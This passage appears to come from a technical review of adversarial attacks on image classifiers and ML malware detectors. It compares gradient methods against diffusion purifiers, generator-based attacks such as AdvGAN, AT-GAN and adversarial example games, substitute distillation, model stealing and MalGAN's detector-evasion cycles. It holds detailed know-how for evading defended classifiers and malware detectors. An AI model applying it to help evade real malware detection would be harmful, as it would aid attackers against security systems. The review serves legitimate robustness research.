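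DiffPure's own evaluation used the adjoint method to avoid the problem. This method reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, so it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* instead differentiates through a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The attack in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) by Du, Hill and Cai saves only the image after each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients with constant memory use, at about twice the running time.

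The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-style attacks with a budget of 8. Its accuracy without an attack is about 89%.

| Gradient used for the purifier | Accuracy under attack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | 81.5% | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* |
| Adjoint method | 74.4% | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* |
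| Surrogate with fewer steps | 46.8% | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* |
| Exact | 43.5% | Du and colleagues |

Du and colleagues argue that reliable evaluation needs exact gradients. Against an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps, exact gradients reduced accuracy to 6.1%, compared with 49.8% under BPDA. Exact gradients made much less difference for DiffPure, where the surrogate process, which needs less computation, came within about 3 points of Du and colleagues' result, although the two papers used different samples of about 500 images.

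Attacking through a trained copy of the defense worked well against compressors but failed against a diffusion purifier. When Räber and colleagues trained a copy to imitate the purifier, accuracy under the resulting attack was 69%, compared with 68% without any attack. They suspect that the copy couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

The computation required already limits what researchers test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) evaluates a purifier for speech recordings with 20 PGD steps and 8 draws per step, which takes 160 runs of the whole defence per recording. To limit computation, it uses the identity gradient in the attack and leaves out a competing defence that needs three diffusion passes per run. Judging by the image results, the identity gradient probably makes the purifier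 look stronger than it is.

### The cost of one update

The cost of one training update per image is roughly

C = c_G + m · ( c_T + c_f )

where c_G, c_T and c_f are the costs of a forward and backward pass through the generator, the preprocessing and the classifier. The generator's cost appears only once because all m draws share the same altered image.

In the table, one unit is the compute needed for a pass through the classifier, and the generator and the denoiser are assumed to take one unit each. The figure for diffusion comes from DiffPure's timings on CIFAR-10, where purification raised the time for one prediction from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds, a factor of about 190. The calculation assumes that the backward pass slows by the same factor.

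| Defence | m = 1 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 + 1 = 2 | not needed |
| Denoiser | 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 | not needed |
| Randomised smoothing | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 20 · 1 = 21 |
| Diffusion purification | 1 + 190 = 191 | 1 + 20 · 190 = 3,801 |

With 20 draws, an update against diffusion purification takes 3,801 units of compute, about 1,900 times as much as one against an adversarially trained classifier. Recomputing the steps to save memory would roughly double the compute, while using a surrogate process with a tenth of the steps would reduce the 3,801 units to about 400.

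### The ceiling on retraining

Let E be the share of images on which at least one change within the budget makes the defended classifier wrong, including images it mislabels anyway. No generator limited to that budget can cause an error rate above E, even after retraining. If the old generator causes errors on a share S of the images, the transfer gap is at most E − S.

The exact value of E is usually unknown, but the strongest attack so far gives a lower limit and a certificate gives an upper limit. Cohen and colleagues, for example, certified 49% of labels at a radius of 0.5. Retraining can't make a generator with perturbations shorter than 0.5 succeed on those images, so it can't push the classifier's error rate above 51%.

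For a randomised defence, E also depends on what counts as an error, because one unlucky draw can mislabel an image that the defence usually gets right. Du and colleagues therefore judge each attacked image by 50 purifications. When they attacked the same 60 images three times, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image, and from 55% to 58% with 50. Räber and colleagues started with 64 images that a diffusion purifier had handled correctly and checked them after each of 100 PGD steps. Average accuracy over the second half of the attack was 28.1%, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every check, so counting every error as a success would make the attack look much stronger.

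### The MNIST challenge

The best-documented test of a generator trained on a robust classifier comes from a public competition. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on an adversarially trained MNIST network. They published the architecture, the training code and another network trained the same way, but kept the target network's weights secret until October 2017. A second leaderboard then ranked attacks that had full access to those weights.

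Xiao and colleagues had full access to the public network when they compared AdvGAN with per-image attacks. The last row of the table comes from *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018), which introduced a stronger per-image attack and ran it with 50 random restarts.

| Attack on the public network | Accuracy left | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 93.7% | 6.3% |
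| Slow optimisation attack | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| AdvGAN | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Distributionally adversarial attack | 88.7% | 11.3% |

AdvGAN reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76% without access to its weights. It took first place, ahead of a PGD attack built on three adversarially trained copies of the network, which reduced accuracy to 93.54%. The network misclassified only about 7% of the digits under AdvGAN's attack, but the AdvGAN paper's abstract mentions first place "with 92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread as the attack's success rate.

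Full access raised the error rate AdvGAN caused from about 7% to 11%, a transfer gap of roughly 4 points. The two figures come from different networks, but the networks seem about equally robust, since the distributionally adversarial attack left 88.7% accuracy on the public one and 88.79% on the secret one. The generator behind the 7% figure was probably trained against a similar robust network. Full access might have produced a larger increase over a generator trained against an undefended network.

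The full-access leaderboard suggests that 11% is close to the ceiling. Its best entry, from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%, and the organisers stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. In the three years after the distributionally adversarial attack, new attacks lowered accuracy by only another 0.8 points. E is therefore at least 12% for the secret network and probably not much higher, although a leaderboard can't prove that. On the public network, comparing AdvGAN with the stronger per-image attack changes its amortisation gap from about −3 points to about +0.2, so AdvGAN could hardly have gained much from more training.

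### Adapting a pretrained generator

Two other attacks start from a generator that already produces realistic pictures and retrain it against each target classifier. The generator creates each picture from random numbers and a class label, such as "horse", and retraining makes it more likely to produce horses that the classifier mislabels. Because there is no original image to stay close to, these attacks have no fixed perturbation budget and the ceiling above doesn't apply.

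Tsai (2018), in *Adaptive GAN*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, keeps the generator's usual training objective and adds an attack loss:

L_attack = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f(x′) ≠ t ] · J( f(x′), t )

J is the classification loss for the target class t. The indicator 1[…] removes every picture that the classifier already assigns to t, so the generator stops changing them. Tsai found that without the indicator, the generator started adding the strokes of a real 2 to a "1" that was meant to pass for a "2".

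On the robust network from the CIFAR-10 version of the challenge, two epochs of retraining reduced accuracy by 12%. Tsai doesn't say whether this is in percentage points or relative to the earlier accuracy. The attack's highest success rate was 61.9%, compared with 52.9% for 20 steps of PGD. On the MNIST network it was 99.9%, compared with 10.4% for PGD with restarts. Tsai concedes that the comparison is unfair, because only PGD had to respect the budget, and that some of the CIFAR-10 pictures are unconvincing. Mislabeling an unclear picture isn't necessarily an adversarial error. Tsai also calls the need to retrain whenever the defender changes the model a clear downside, but considers it manageable because retraining takes only a few epochs.

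Wang, He and Hopcroft (2019), in *AT-GAN*, make the comparison that most studies leave out, between a generator retrained on the defended classifier and one carried over. They train an ordinary image generator, copy it, and adapt the copy to the target by minimising

L = α · L_a + β · ‖ G_original(z, y) + P − G_attack(z, y) ‖₂

L_a is the attack loss, z the random input, y the class of the picture, and P a small amount of noise. The second term discourages large differences between each new picture and the one the original generator would have produced from the same input, but it sets no firm limit.

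A generator was adapted separately to each version of the network Model C. Adversarial examples made on Model A, which has a different architecture, were also tested on Model C. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes instead of the digits in MNIST.

| Training of Model C | MNIST, adapted to C | MNIST, from A | Gap | Fashion-MNIST, adapted to C | Fashion-MNIST, from A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
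| Ordinary | 99.3% | 65.3% | 34 points | 98.0% | 58.0% | 40 points |
| One-step adversarial | 95.8% | 24.6% | 71 points | 88.9% | 22.7% | 66 points |
| Ensemble adversarial | 96.9% | 27.9% | 69 points | 93.9% | 32.0% | 62 points |
| Iterative adversarial | 90.0% | 17.2% | 73 points | 91.6% | 15.2% | 76 points |

Adapting the generator to Model C recovered nearly all the success lost to the defences. The gap is 34 to 40 points even without a defence, so a good part of it comes from the change of architecture.

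AdvGAN's gap of 4 points is much smaller than these, probably mainly because of the perturbation budget. Mądry's network makes errors on only about 12% of digits within its budget, so no amount of retraining could have produced a gap of 70 points there. AT-GAN can go beyond the changes that adversarial training taught the classifier to resist, so its high success rates are weak evidence of how well a generator would do within the defence's budget.

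Starting from a pretrained generator doesn't guarantee quick retraining. AT-GAN's settings list 500 "epochs" for MNIST and 1,000 for Fashion-MNIST, compared with two in Tsai's CIFAR-10 example. But the AT-GAN paper also calls PGD steps "epochs", so the word may mean single updates here.

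## Retraining by querying the defended classifier

An attacker who can't see the defended classifier's weights can't compute the gradient needed to update the generator. If the attacker can query the classifier, they can train a substitute on its outputs and use the substitute's gradient to update the generator.

The substitute imitates the whole defended system, including any purification step, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through that step. But the generator learns to exploit the substitute's errors, whether or not the target shares them.

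Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used substitute models to compute a separate perturbation for each image. They started with 100 or 150 images, queried the target for labels and trained a substitute on them. They then moved each image a small step in a direction that changed the substitute's output, queried the target for new labels, retrained the substitute and repeated the process. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that such queries help because the attacker can choose inputs that reveal where the target's decision boundary lies, so the substitute learns that particular boundary as well as the general task.

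### Static and dynamic distillation

Distillation means training one network on another's outputs. Xiao and colleagues tried two versions of it with AdvGAN. In static distillation, the attacker fits the substitute f once, on ordinary images:

min over f of E[ H( f(x), b(x) ) ]

Here b(x) is the target's output and H is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The attacker then freezes f and trains the generator against it with AdvGAN's usual objective, without querying the target on any altered image.

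Dynamic distillation updates the generator and the substitute in turn. Round i has two steps, each starting from the previous round's weights.

1. The attacker keeps the substitute fᵢ₋₁ fixed and updates the generator to Gᵢ.
2. The attacker keeps Gᵢ fixed, queries the target on the generator's new outputs, and updates the substitute to fᵢ by minimising

E[ H( f(x), b(x) ) ] + E[ H( f(x + Gᵢ(x)), b(x + Gᵢ(x)) ) ]

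The second term penalises the substitute for disagreeing with the target on the generator's own outputs. Its effect on targeted success was large.

| Target classifier | Static | Dynamic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 62.7 points |
| MNIST, B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 23.5 points |
| MNIST, C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% | 68.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% | 68.5 points |

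The gain is smallest for network C, probably because the substitute had C's architecture and so resembled it from the start. On CIFAR-10, static distillation may not have worked at all, since an attack with no effect could score about 10% there. Against the Wide ResNet, AdvGAN succeeded on 99.3% of images with full access to the weights, 17.5 points more than with dynamic distillation.

This attack still depends on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack that doesn't. The generator learns only from the substitute's gradient, and its examples have to transfer to the target. But the attacker now keeps correcting the substitute on the kind of input the generator produces.

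### Why agreement on clean inputs is not enough

Suppose every clean picture has two features, a and b, which both equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The target uses only a. The substitute computes 0.2a + 0.8b and outputs "cat" if this is positive. The two agree on every clean picture, however many the attacker tries.

A generator trained on this substitute will mostly change b. Lowering b from 1 to −1 in a cat picture takes the substitute's score from 1 to −0.6, so the substitute classifies the picture as a dog. Querying the target shows that it still classifies the altered picture as a cat. To match that label, the substitute has to weight a more heavily than b, for example 0.6 to 0.4. The generator can now fool the substitute by lowering a, which also fools the target.

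Substitutes sometimes disagree with their targets even on natural images. *HODA* (2021) sorted the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images into ten groups by classification difficulty and found that substitutes agreed with their targets less often on harder images. Disagreement is probably more common on adversarial examples, because a generator is trained to produce inputs that the substitute gets wrong.

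Results from Papernot and colleagues suggest that a substitute's clean accuracy still matters for how well its adversarial examples transfer, although they saw no strong link between the two. Their nine substitutes for a single MNIST target had accuracies of 69% to 83% and transfer rates of 43% to 76%, with a correlation of about 0.88. The substitute with the highest accuracy and transfer rate also shared the target's architecture, so accuracy may not be the whole explanation.

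Hu and Tan had the same problem with malware when they attacked a random forest, a detector that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained a substitute on the forest's classifications of unaltered programs, then attacked the substitute with a gradient method that changes one program at a time. The forest still detected 91.0% of the altered test programs. Adding queries on altered training programs reduced detection to 46.2% on those programs but only to 90.1% on the test set. The substitute had learned the forest's classifications of the queried programs but not a rule that held for new ones.

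Hu and Tan's generator, MalGAN, reduced the detection rate of the same kind of forest to 0.2% on test programs. They attribute the difference to the neural network's greater capacity to make complex changes. Shared weights may also help, since a generator trained on many programs at once has to find changes that work for more than one.

### Queries to defended image classifiers

Xiao and colleagues compared static and dynamic distillation on undefended classifiers. Their separate test on defended classifiers used a substitute built from the original, undefended network, so the attacker never queried a defended classifier. The gains of up to 68 points therefore don't show how much success an attacker could recover by querying the defended classifier.

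The gains from querying are limited, because the best possible substitute is an exact copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) recovered copies of small networks that matched the originals up to rounding errors, and adversarial examples made on the copies transferred 100% of the time. An attacker with such a copy has the same information as one with full access and can do no better. On Mądry's MNIST networks, full access added only about 4 points to AdvGAN's success, so queries could hardly have added more.

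Papernot and colleagues queried defended targets. They adversarially trained MNIST networks on FGSM examples, then attacked them with FGSM examples computed on either the target itself or a substitute.

| Budget used in the defence | Budget of the attack | Success, computed on the target | Success, computed on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
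| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

The same examples fooled the substitute between 94% and 99.8% of the time, so the low figures come from poor transfer or the target's robustness, not from a weak attack on the substitute. Against the weaker defence, attacking through the substitute worked better than attacking with full access to the target. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which the target's gradient becomes uninformative although adversarial examples still exist nearby. The substitute has no such defence, so its gradient remains informative. The stronger defence is probably less robust than the 1.3% suggests, since the attack took only one step and the network had trained on attacks of that same kind.

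Masking also explains why substitutes defeated defensive distillation, an older defence that flattens the classifier's gradients around its training images. FGSM failed when computed directly on the distilled network, but worked at every setting tested when computed on a substitute. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) trained the substitute differently and succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often as this substitute attack against a defence that randomly deletes input features. Imitation doesn't work against every randomised defence, though. Räber and colleagues trained a copy of a diffusion purifier, and it was almost useless for attacking the original.

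Adversarial training may make a classifier easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) queried classifiers of street-view house numbers with unrelated ImageNet pictures and trained copies on the outputs. With 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinary classifier was 57.2% accurate, while copies of adversarially trained ones reached up to 65.4%. With 50,000 queries, the gap shrank to about 2 percentage points. The copies of defended classifiers also inherited some of their resistance to adversarial examples. This could help an attacker, because robust surrogates tend to work better against robust targets, but Khaled and colleagues didn't test attacks built on the copies. Their defence was fairly mild, because they added a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data instead of generating new ones as the classifier changed.

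Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, provide the closest available test on a strongly defended target, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against PGD with a budget of 8. Their attacker sees only labels and has no real images. A generator supplies artificial training pictures, and the attacker moves each one towards the point where the copy is least certain of its answer:

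xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ H( f(xᵗ) ) )

In this formula, H is the entropy of the copy's output, which is highest when the copy assigns every class the same probability. The target labels the resulting pictures, and the copy trains on those labels. The table shows the success of 20-step PGD attacks computed on different networks and tested on the defended target.

| Network used to compute the attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 |
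|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 13.5% | 31.3% | 49.0% |
| Copy trained with uncertain pictures | 10.5% | 24.6% | 39.3% |
| Separate robust network, trained on the target's data | 10.3% | 24.3% | 40.4% |
| Copy made with an older method, DFMS-HL | 6.1% | 14.5% | 23.9% |

"Success" here evidently means the increase in error, since the 31.3% for full access equals the fall in the target's accuracy from 82.6% to 51.3%. At that budget, the new copy recovered 79% of the full-access result and the older one 46%. Two other older methods did worse, at 9% to 10%. The attacker needed about 38 million queries. A robust network trained on the target's own data did just as well without any, so the queries seem mainly to have made up for missing data.

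These are per-image attacks, and a generator trained on the same copy would probably do a little worse because of amortisation. Dynamic distillation might also choose less useful queries. When Yuan and colleagues queried the target with adversarial examples, much as dynamic distillation does, the copy was 67.8% accurate on clean images and 27.9% accurate under AutoAttack. A copy trained by querying with uncertain images scored 77.9% and 39.5%. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare how well attacks made on the two copies transferred to the target, but the second copy was clearly a closer imitation.

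### MalGAN and mutual retraining

Research on malware detection has gone further than image research in testing what happens when both sides retrain. A malware detector classifies programs as benign or malicious. MalGAN represents each program as a list of 160 ones and zeros, each recording whether the program uses a particular system function. Hu and Tan let the generator add features but not remove any, because removing a function might break the program.

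The generator takes the program's list m and some random numbers and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every feature. Rounding gives a list o′ of features to add, so the altered program has every feature in either m or o′. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the unrounded values o. If D is the substitute's estimate of the probability that a program is malicious, the generator minimises

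L_G = E[ log D( max(m, o) ) ]

MalGAN trains its substitute on the labels that the real detector gives to altered malware and benign programs. It updates these labels throughout training, which makes it an early form of dynamic distillation, a year before AdvGAN. Unlike the image attacks, MalGAN has no perturbation budget, so it can add any number of features. A detector that resists small changes might still fail against such an attack.

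Hu and Tan tested the attack on six kinds of detector, using about 180,000 programs. When the attacker and the detectors had the same training data, the detectors found 92% to 96% of the malware in the test set before the attack and at most 0.2% after it. With separate training data, they found at most 2.1% after the attack.

Hu and Tan next retrained the random forest on MalGAN's altered samples, and detection rose to 100%. When they retrained MalGAN against the updated forest, detection fell to 0% within one epoch, whereas the first round of training had taken about 40 epochs to bring detection close to zero. They repeated this cycle ten times with the same result. They concluded that defenders can't keep up and that machine-learning detectors can hardly work under these conditions.

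Later research kept the basic design. For example, *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) applies it to graphs of an app's function calls. In *Mal-LSGAN*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021) changed the network's internal functions and replaced the logarithmic loss with a least-squares one, which penalises the squared distance from the desired output. In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) also used a least-squares loss and added a second detector to the generator's training. This detector learns to tell benign programs from the generator's outputs, while the substitute continues to imitate the target.

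Hoang and colleagues repeated the retraining cycle with all three generators on 20,000 programs. In each cell below, the first number is the detection rate on test programs after the original attack, and the second is the rate after the defender retrained the detector and the attacker then retrained the generator. Before the attacker retrained the generator, the retrained detectors caught 100% of the altered samples in every case.

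| Detector | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 31.8% → 17.0% | 20.6% → 100% | 2.4% → 0.3% |
| Decision tree | 6.3% → 36.9% | 1.2% → 20.1% | 0.1% → 0.9% |
| AdaBoost | 15.9% → 20.7% | 14.0% → 14.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 51.3% → 43.6% | 14.1% → 100% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.3% → 87.3% | 1.0% → 11.1% | 0.2% → 14.7% |

(AdaBoost and gradient boosting combine many simple classifiers, while nearest neighbours gives a program the label of the most similar known ones.)

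Retraining the generator usually lowered detection, but in 10 of the 15 comparisons detection was still higher than after the first attack. Mal-LSGAN made no progress against two retrained detectors. Hoang and colleagues don't explain why, and the least-squares loss can't be the whole reason because Mal-D2GAN uses one too. Retraining lasted 5 epochs, compared with 20 for the original training, so some generators may have needed longer.

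MalGAN may also have done poorly because its training was short. In the 2017 study, it brought the random forest close to 0% only after about 40 epochs, twice as many as it had in the 2025 study. The two studies also used different programs, so the 2025 results aren't strong evidence that the original ones were wrong. They do show that an attacker can't rely on a single epoch of training to succeed in every round.

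### The claim that defenders cannot keep up

Hu and Tan's argument depends on timing. The defender has to find and label altered malware before retraining the detector, and the malware can spread in the meantime. The attacker can start working against a new detector as soon as it comes out. In their experiment, however, the defender immediately had a large supply of the generator's samples, and the attacker could immediately query the new detector without limit.

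One epoch takes little computing time but can take many queries. If it covers all the training programs, the attacker needs labels for about 108,000 programs, although it could reuse some answers for benign programs that don't change. The number of queries matters little if the detector runs on the attacker's own computer, as Hu and Tan assume when they say that malware authors can get a copy, but it matters much more if the detector runs on a remote server. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* says that most malware detectors limit queries, but it also presents an attack that needs only one query.

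*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the number of queries allowed and the share of malware that evades detection. Rashid and Such (2023) tested *MalProtect*, a defence that looks for suspicious patterns in the sequence of queries from all users. Attacks that repeatedly altered a program evaded earlier monitoring systems more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. MalProtect detected the attacks after two to seven queries on average, depending on the dataset.

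MalProtect's results don't transfer directly to MalGAN, which queries the detector about many different programs instead of refining one. Rashid and Such mostly rely on ordinary rate limits against that kind of attack, expecting them to make training a substitute less practical. These results don't show how MalGAN's retraining would fare against MalProtect and rate limits combined.

A defender can also avoid some of the delay by producing adversarial samples before an attacker does. In *LSGAN-AT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on samples from their own generator, and the detector recognised more than 65% of adversarial malware. *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector against Powerful Adversary* (2025) trains detectors through a simulated contest with an attacker. In *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, Doan, Yang and colleagues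 (2023) combined adversarial training with Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights. This improved robustness to stronger attacks by up to 15% on a dataset of more than 20 million samples. These gains are much smaller than the jump to 100% in the retraining experiments, where the detector only had to recognise samples from the same generator used to retrain it.

The 100% detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms. Neither Hu and Tan nor Hoang and colleagues report how many benign programs their retrained detectors flagged. A detector that labeled every program malicious would also score 100%, and no generator could evade it. Without the false-alarm rate, readers can't judge how good the defender's position was at any point in the cycle.

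MalGAN's feature lists favour the attacker because the generator changes the same 160 features that the detector uses, and Hu and Tan assume that the attacker knows which ones they are. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes an improved, more realistic version with separate feature lists for the attacker and the detector. A detector that also used features outside the generator's list might still recognise the malware, because the attack would leave those features unchanged.

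A feature list that evades detection does not guarantee a working program. MalGAN's rule against removing features makes a working program more likely, but the experiment measured only whether the altered lists evaded detection. Rashid and Such cite earlier research in which more than 60% of samples made under comparable restrictions ran as expected in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If 60% of MalGAN's samples worked, then at a detection rate of 0%, 60% would be both undetected and functional.

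## Reusing one generator against several defences

Retraining a generator, with full access or with queries, adapts it to one defended classifier at a time, so the attacker has to retrain it whenever the defender changes the classifier again. Several attacks try to avoid this. The fixes that need the least extra work, smoothing the generator's output or stopping its training early, helped CDA against older defences but probably do little against strong adversarial training. More ambitious attacks train the generator against a whole class of classifiers at once, or keep a trained network fixed and search for a better input to it whenever the target changes. An attacker can also train the generator once on a surrogate that has more in common with defended classifiers.

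### Training against a whole class of classifiers

Most generators learn from a frozen surrogate. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, let the surrogate learn as well. The generator g alters images to raise the surrogate's loss, and the surrogate f learns to label the altered images correctly. The objective is

max over g of min over f in F of E[ ℓ( f(g(x, y, z)), y ) ]

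where x is an image, y its true label, z a random input and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. Every altered image has to stay within the perturbation budget. F is the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers that the attacker thinks the target belongs to. It could contain every network with a certain architecture, or fewer if the attacker also knows how the defender trains. The attacker needs data similar to the target's training data but never queries the target.

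Adversarial training involves nearly the same optimization problem as this attack, but with the minimum and maximum in the opposite order. The defender is left with a trained classifier, whereas the attacker is left with a generator that can be used on new targets without further training.

Bose and colleagues state that the optimal generator can attack any classifier in F. What they prove is a guaranteed minimum. Let v be the value of the game, the expected loss when both sides play optimally. The optimal generator g* then satisfies

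E[ ℓ( f(g*(x, y, z)), y ) ] ≥ v  for every f in F

because v is the lowest loss that any classifier in F can reach against g*.

Suppose F contains two classifiers, and the attacker can add either stripes or dots to an image. Stripes fool the first classifier on 80% of images and the second on 10%, while dots fool them on 20% and 70%. A generator that always adds stripes has a worst-case success rate of 10%, and one that always adds dots has a worst-case rate of 20%. If it adds stripes with probability 5/12 and dots otherwise, it fools each classifier on 45% of images. The generator takes a random input so that it can mix patterns in this way. If F also contains a third classifier that stripes and dots each fool on only 5% of images, no mixture has a worst-case rate above 5%. An attack can therefore be optimal against "any classifier in the class" and still be weak if the class contains a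 very robust classifier.

The guarantee also depends on reaching equilibrium, a pair of generator and classifier where neither can do better by changing alone. Bose and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the loss is convex, the generator can produce any change within the budget, and F is convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of two classifiers in F gives another classifier in F. Linear classifiers on fixed features meet the last condition, but neural networks with a fixed architecture don't, so the proof doesn't cover them. Even when an equilibrium exists, alternating gradient updates aren't guaranteed to reach it.

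If training stops short, the generator still guarantees a minimum loss for classifiers in F, but a lower one. The attacker could estimate this minimum by training a fresh classifier from F on the finished generator's images and measuring the lowest loss it reaches. Bose and colleagues call the lowest achievable loss the F-entropy and show that it never rises as F grows. Widening F to cover more defences can therefore weaken the guarantee for each of them.

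Whether a defended classifier belongs to F depends on the defence. Adversarial training changes only the weights, so an adversarially trained ResNet-18 is still in the class of all ResNet-18s. A ResNet-18 behind a purifier computes a different kind of function, so the guarantee would cover it only if the attacker had included such combinations in F.

One case has an exact solution. For linear classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the optimal generator is

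g*(x, y) = x − y · ε · sign(w*)

where w* holds the weights of a linear classifier trained to resist this very attack (and none of the weights is zero). This is an FGSM step computed on a hardened classifier. So, at least here, the attack that works best against the whole class is one built on a robust surrogate.

In practice the surrogate also has to do well on unaltered images, since a real target would. Bose and colleagues therefore add its loss on clean data, multiplied by a weight λ, to the game's objective, and report that a non-zero λ is essential for the strongest attacks. If v_λ is the value of this new game, the attack loss on a target f is guaranteed to be at least v_λ minus λ times f's clean loss, so the guarantee is weaker for targets that do poorly on clean images. During training, the generator receives up to 20 updates on the same batch before the surrogate is updated. The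 attack was strongest when the surrogate's updates also included adversarial training, for example on PGD examples. Bose and colleagues think a robust surrogate gives the generator a richer signal to learn from.

### Results on defended targets

The table gives error rates on defended networks, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. "AEG" is the generator from the adversarial example game. For each network, the table compares it with the best of the per-image transfer attacks.

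| Target and defence | No attack | Best per-image attack | AEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, ensemble adversarial training | 0.8% | 43.4% | 65.0% |
| MNIST B, ensemble adversarial training | 0.7% | 22.8% | 50.0% |
| MNIST C, ensemble adversarial training | 0.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MNIST D, ensemble adversarial training | 1.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, PGD adversarial training | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
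| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ensemble adversarial training | 16.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, ensemble adversarial training | 12.8% | 28.8% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, ensemble adversarial training | 21.5% | 31.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training | 14.8% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

AEG performs best in every row. Bose and colleagues report average relative improvements of 54.1% on MNIST and 40.3% on CIFAR-10, but the average gain on both datasets is 12 percentage points. The PGD-trained network raises the relative figure for MNIST considerably, because its increase from 3.1% to 5.9% counts as a 90% improvement.

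PGD training resists AEG far better than ensemble adversarial training does. AEG raises the error of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by about 9 points. On a similar network, Mądry and colleagues' PGD attack added about 1 point when the examples were crafted on an undefended copy and 23 when they were crafted on a defended one. Bose and colleagues started from non-robust source models, so hardening the surrogate during the game seems to have helped, but AEG still added much less error than an attacker could get from a good robust surrogate.

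The attacker knew each target's architecture, which suggests that a separate generator was used for each, so these tests don't quite show one generator beating ten defences. Each row also covers only one defended network, so the differences between rows may partly be luck.

A separate test on undefended CIFAR-10 networks did measure transfer across architectures. A generator trained with a ResNet-18 surrogate caused error rates between 80.2% and 97.1% on five architectures, although the theory doesn't cover targets outside F. With a Wide ResNet surrogate, the first version of the attack caused an error rate of only 40.8% on VGG-16, well below the 69.1% of the best per-image attack, while a revised version reached 86.2%. The method's appeal is its guarantee, but such a large difference between versions would be expected if training doesn't reliably reach the equilibrium. Bose and colleagues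 also name scaling to ImageNet as a major unsolved challenge.

### Keeping the generator and searching its input

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, leave the generator's weights alone and change what goes into its second half. Their attack, TREMBA, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, the embedding, and a decoder D that turns z into a perturbation:

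δ = ε · tanh( D(z) )

Tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than ε. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values, and the layer sizes give an embedding of 1,568 numbers.

The attacker trains the encoder and decoder together on one or more surrogates. The margin loss is similar to AdvGAN's, but it keeps rewarding the generator for a larger margin long after the surrogate misclassifies the input. A larger margin tends to make the attack transfer better.

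For a new target, the attacker starts from the embedding that the encoder produces and improves it with queries. Each step draws b random variations ν₁, …, ν_b around z, using Gaussian noise of strength σ. The attacker queries the target with the image that each variation produces, computes the attack loss L_k from the returned scores (low when the attack is going well), and updates

z ← z − ( η / (b · σ²) ) · Σ L_k · (ν_k − z)

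where η sets the step size. The update moves z away from variations with a high loss. It estimates a gradient without seeing the target's weights, and searching 1,568 numbers is much easier than searching every pixel. The experiments used 20 variations per step, so each step took 20 queries.

The generator needs no retraining, but TREMBA must repeat the search for every image and every target. It therefore loses the main advantage of a generator, which is needing only one forward pass. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, accordingly classifies TREMBA as a score-based attack, not a transfer attack.

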